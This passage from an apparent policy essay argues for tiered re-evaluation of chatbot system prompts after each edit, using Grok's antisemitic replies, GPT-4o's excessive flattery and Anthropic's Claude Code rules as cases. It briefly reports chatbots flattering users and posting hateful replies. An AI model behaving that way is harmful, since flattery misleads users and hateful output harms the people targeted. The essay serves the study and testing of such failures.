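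### Full re-evaluation or tiers

The simplest rule would be to repeat the whole evaluation after every edit. Developers would then not have to predict an edit's effects, which is hard to do. In July, xAI concluded that even lines filed under "Formatting" had contributed to Grok's antisemitic replies.

Changes can also cause harm in combination that none would cause alone. Ezell and colleagues cite the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. Those were training changes, but Anthropic's length limit was a similar case with prompts. A company that tests each edit only against the behavior it is meant to alter may never look for such combinations.

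The objection to requiring a full evaluation for every prompt edit is that it would take time and money. xAI edited Grok's prompt at least three times between 8 and 15 July. If a full evaluation, with outside experts trying to provoke bad replies, took two weeks, the first repair would still have been in testing when xAI wanted to make the last. Meanwhile, xAI would have had to leave the faulty version in use or keep the bot off. Such a rule might also encourage engineers to save up their edits and release them together, which would make it harder to find the cause of a problem.

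A company can avoid part of the delay by restoring a prompt, code and model that it has already tested together, which needs no new evaluation if the records are good. If the model has changed since then, restoring the old prompt does require a new evaluation, because the company may not have tested that prompt with the new model.

For new edits, a tiered rule is more practical. Every change to the assembled instructions, whatever caused it, goes through the same broad test of ordinary threads, hostile threads and past failures. A few thousand replies take hours to generate, and software can score most of them. Some edits then also get deeper tests, such as ablations, expert red-teaming and new threads written for the occasion. These would include edits that:

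- apply to every reply without naming a subject
- change the bot's character or tone
- touch a line that an earlier evaluation relied on as a safeguard
- produce an unexpected difference in the broad test

Someone still has to sort the edits and may sort them badly. The rule can limit the damage if every edit gets the broad test and sorting can only add more tests. Then, even if an engineer had dismissed "reply like a human" as a matter of style, the hostile threads in the broad test might have exposed the problem.

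A fixed test also becomes less useful over time because engineers learn what is in it and adjust prompts until they pass. The company could replace some of the threads each month and keep the rest for comparison. Even an imperfect broad test would be an improvement at many companies, because developers rarely report any systematic evaluation of their system prompts, according to Neumann and colleagues.

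### Anthropic's rules for Claude Code

Anthropic adopted a version of the tiered rule in April 2026, after the trouble with the length limit. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its engineers to apply edits meant for one model to that model only. Anthropic had added the length limit while preparing for Opus 4.7, but it also affected two older models.

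For changes that could make the model less intelligent, Anthropic promised an even broader set of evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which a change runs for some time before wider release.

A gradual rollout limits the harm from failures that tests miss. If a new prompt makes 0.2% of a bot's 100,000 daily replies hateful, using it for only 1% of requests would cut the hateful replies on the first day from about 200 to about 2. Someone would still have to find those 2 among 1,000, and both would already be public. A gradual rollout therefore supplements testing before release.

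Anthropic's rules would leave two gaps if applied to Grok. They require extra evaluations only for changes that might reduce intelligence, which suits a programming agent. An instruction to reflect a post's tone doesn't make a bot less intelligent, so it would get only the standard evaluations, which might not include hostile threads. The rules also cover only system prompt changes, and two of the three faults that Anthropic was responding to were not prompt edits. Anthropic is improving its code reviews to catch such faults, but a rule based on the assembled input would also have covered an update like xAI's.

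### Evidence for a narrower test

A company can sometimes justify testing less, and the best evidence for doing so is that the assembled input hasn't changed for most requests. For example, software might add a passage only to questions about elections. Engineers can confirm that other inputs are unchanged by comparing thousands of them before and after the edit. The company then needs to test only election questions, the code that detects them, and conversations in which an altered answer might influence a later one.

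A condition written into the prompt is weaker evidence that an edit will affect only certain topics. In August 2026, Willison quoted a notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt about US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June. The notice instructed the model to confirm these events if asked and otherwise to treat the controls like any other political topic. A sensible re-evaluation limited to related topics would cover questions about export controls, Anthropic and American politics. But if the notice is in the prompt for every conversation, only a broad test can show whether it affects responses to unrelated requests, such as a request for a recipe.

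A record of similar edits could eventually justify skipping even that. Suppose Anthropic had added 60 factual notices of this kind to the same model, run the broad test each time and never found an effect on an unrelated subject. By the same calculation used for rare failures, up to 5% of such notices could still have a detectable side effect. A company might accept that risk for a notice about recent news, but not for an instruction about how to treat suicidal users.

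The record would cover only side effects large enough for the broad test to detect, and only edits of the same kind. For example, sixty harmless notices would be no evidence about the effects of an instruction to be funnier. The count would also have to restart with each new model, because the same text can change one model's behavior more than another's.
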